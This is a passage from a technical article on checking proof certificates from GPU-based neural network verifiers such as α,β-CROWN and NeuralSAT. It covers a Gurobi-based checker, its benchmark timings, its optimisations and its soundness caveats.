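
The leading verifiers compute their bounds on graphics processors. Duong and colleagues extended two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, to output certificates. Their format records only how the verifier split the problem. For the claim that y never reaches 2.5, the certificate would list the three cases from the table above, without any multipliers or bounds. The checker reads the network's weights from the ONNX file, so the certificate doesn't include them.

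The checker then has to prove that each case is impossible. It encodes the network, the negated property and the conditions of the case as a mixed-integer program, and uses Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. This makes certificates small and independent of how the verifier computes bounds, but it moves much of the work to the checker. If the verifier needs no splits, as for y ≤ 3, the certificate is a single case with no conditions, and the checker has to solve the whole problem again.

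*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports tests of 25 properties on each of 16 networks. Half the networks were fully connected and half convolutional, with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. With a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding and checking the proof together, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 of the 400 problems. Marabou and its own checker completed 70, only one of them on a convolutional network. Because the limit includes the time to find the proof, this comparison partly measures how much faster NeuralSAT is than Marabou.

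Duong and colleagues later compared just the checkers, on 54 problems that Marabou had proved:

| Checker | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 s | 204 s | 785 s |
| Duong and colleagues' checker | 3 s | 9 s | 38 s |

Their conference slides give 204 and 9 seconds as the medians and 4 and 3 as the means, but the labels must have been swapped. If the median were 204 seconds, at least half of the times would be that long or longer, so the mean would be at least 102 seconds.

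Of the two GPU verifiers, NeuralSAT produces certificates with fewer cases than α,β-CROWN (a mean of 95 against 230), but its cases are harder, with a mean of 601 unstable ReLUs against 414. Before optimisation, 17 problems needed more than 2,000 cases, and the largest needed over 10,000. The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates, depending on the verifier and its settings. The failures came from large trees and from single cases that were too hard for the solver.

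The checker's two most important optimisations together increased the number of problems it completed by 46%. First, it looks for ReLUs that are stable over the whole input set, which removes choices from the mixed-integer program. Second, when it has ruled out one case, it tries to rule out the larger case from which that case was split. If this works, it can skip the rest of that branch.

A certificate accepted by this checker gives a weaker guarantee than one accepted by the Imandra checker, because this checker relies on Gurobi, whose tolerances can hide a solution. Its encoding also needs sound bounds on each ReLU's input, so an error in its bounding code could make it accept a false proof. Duong and colleagues argue by hand that the algorithm is correct. They also tested a version without optimisations, and with a simple stand-in for Gurobi, using CrossHair, a tool that explores the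 possible paths through a Python program. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before running out of time.

The printed algorithm shows how easily a checker can go wrong. It adds the conditions of each case to the same mixed-integer program and never removes them. A literal implementation would add z1 ≥ 0 to a program that already contained z1 < 0, so every later case would appear impossible, whether or not the property holds. The printed version is probably shorthand, because the paper's worked example treats the cases separately. But tests on true properties could not reveal such a bug, and Duong and colleagues' benchmark consists of problems selected because the property holds. The false properties in SoundnessBench would be a useful addition.

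The checker still offers protection because it is a separate program of about 800 lines, while each of the two verifiers has about 20,000. A checker with its own correct encoding of average pooling would have rejected the false proofs caused by auto_LiRPA. The checker currently supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

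GPU verifiers can already output certificates that record how they split a problem but omit the bounds that ruled out each case. A fuller certificate would include the slopes and the bounds on inner nodes, so that a checker could repeat the additions without a solver, as in the example for y ≤ 3. TorchLean does part of this by checking bounds supplied by an external verifier. Fuller certificates would be larger, since α-CROWN can use different slopes for every bound it computes. Checking them in exact arithmetic would remove the need to trust the verifier's rounding, but the result would still apply to the real-valued network, not the deployed one.
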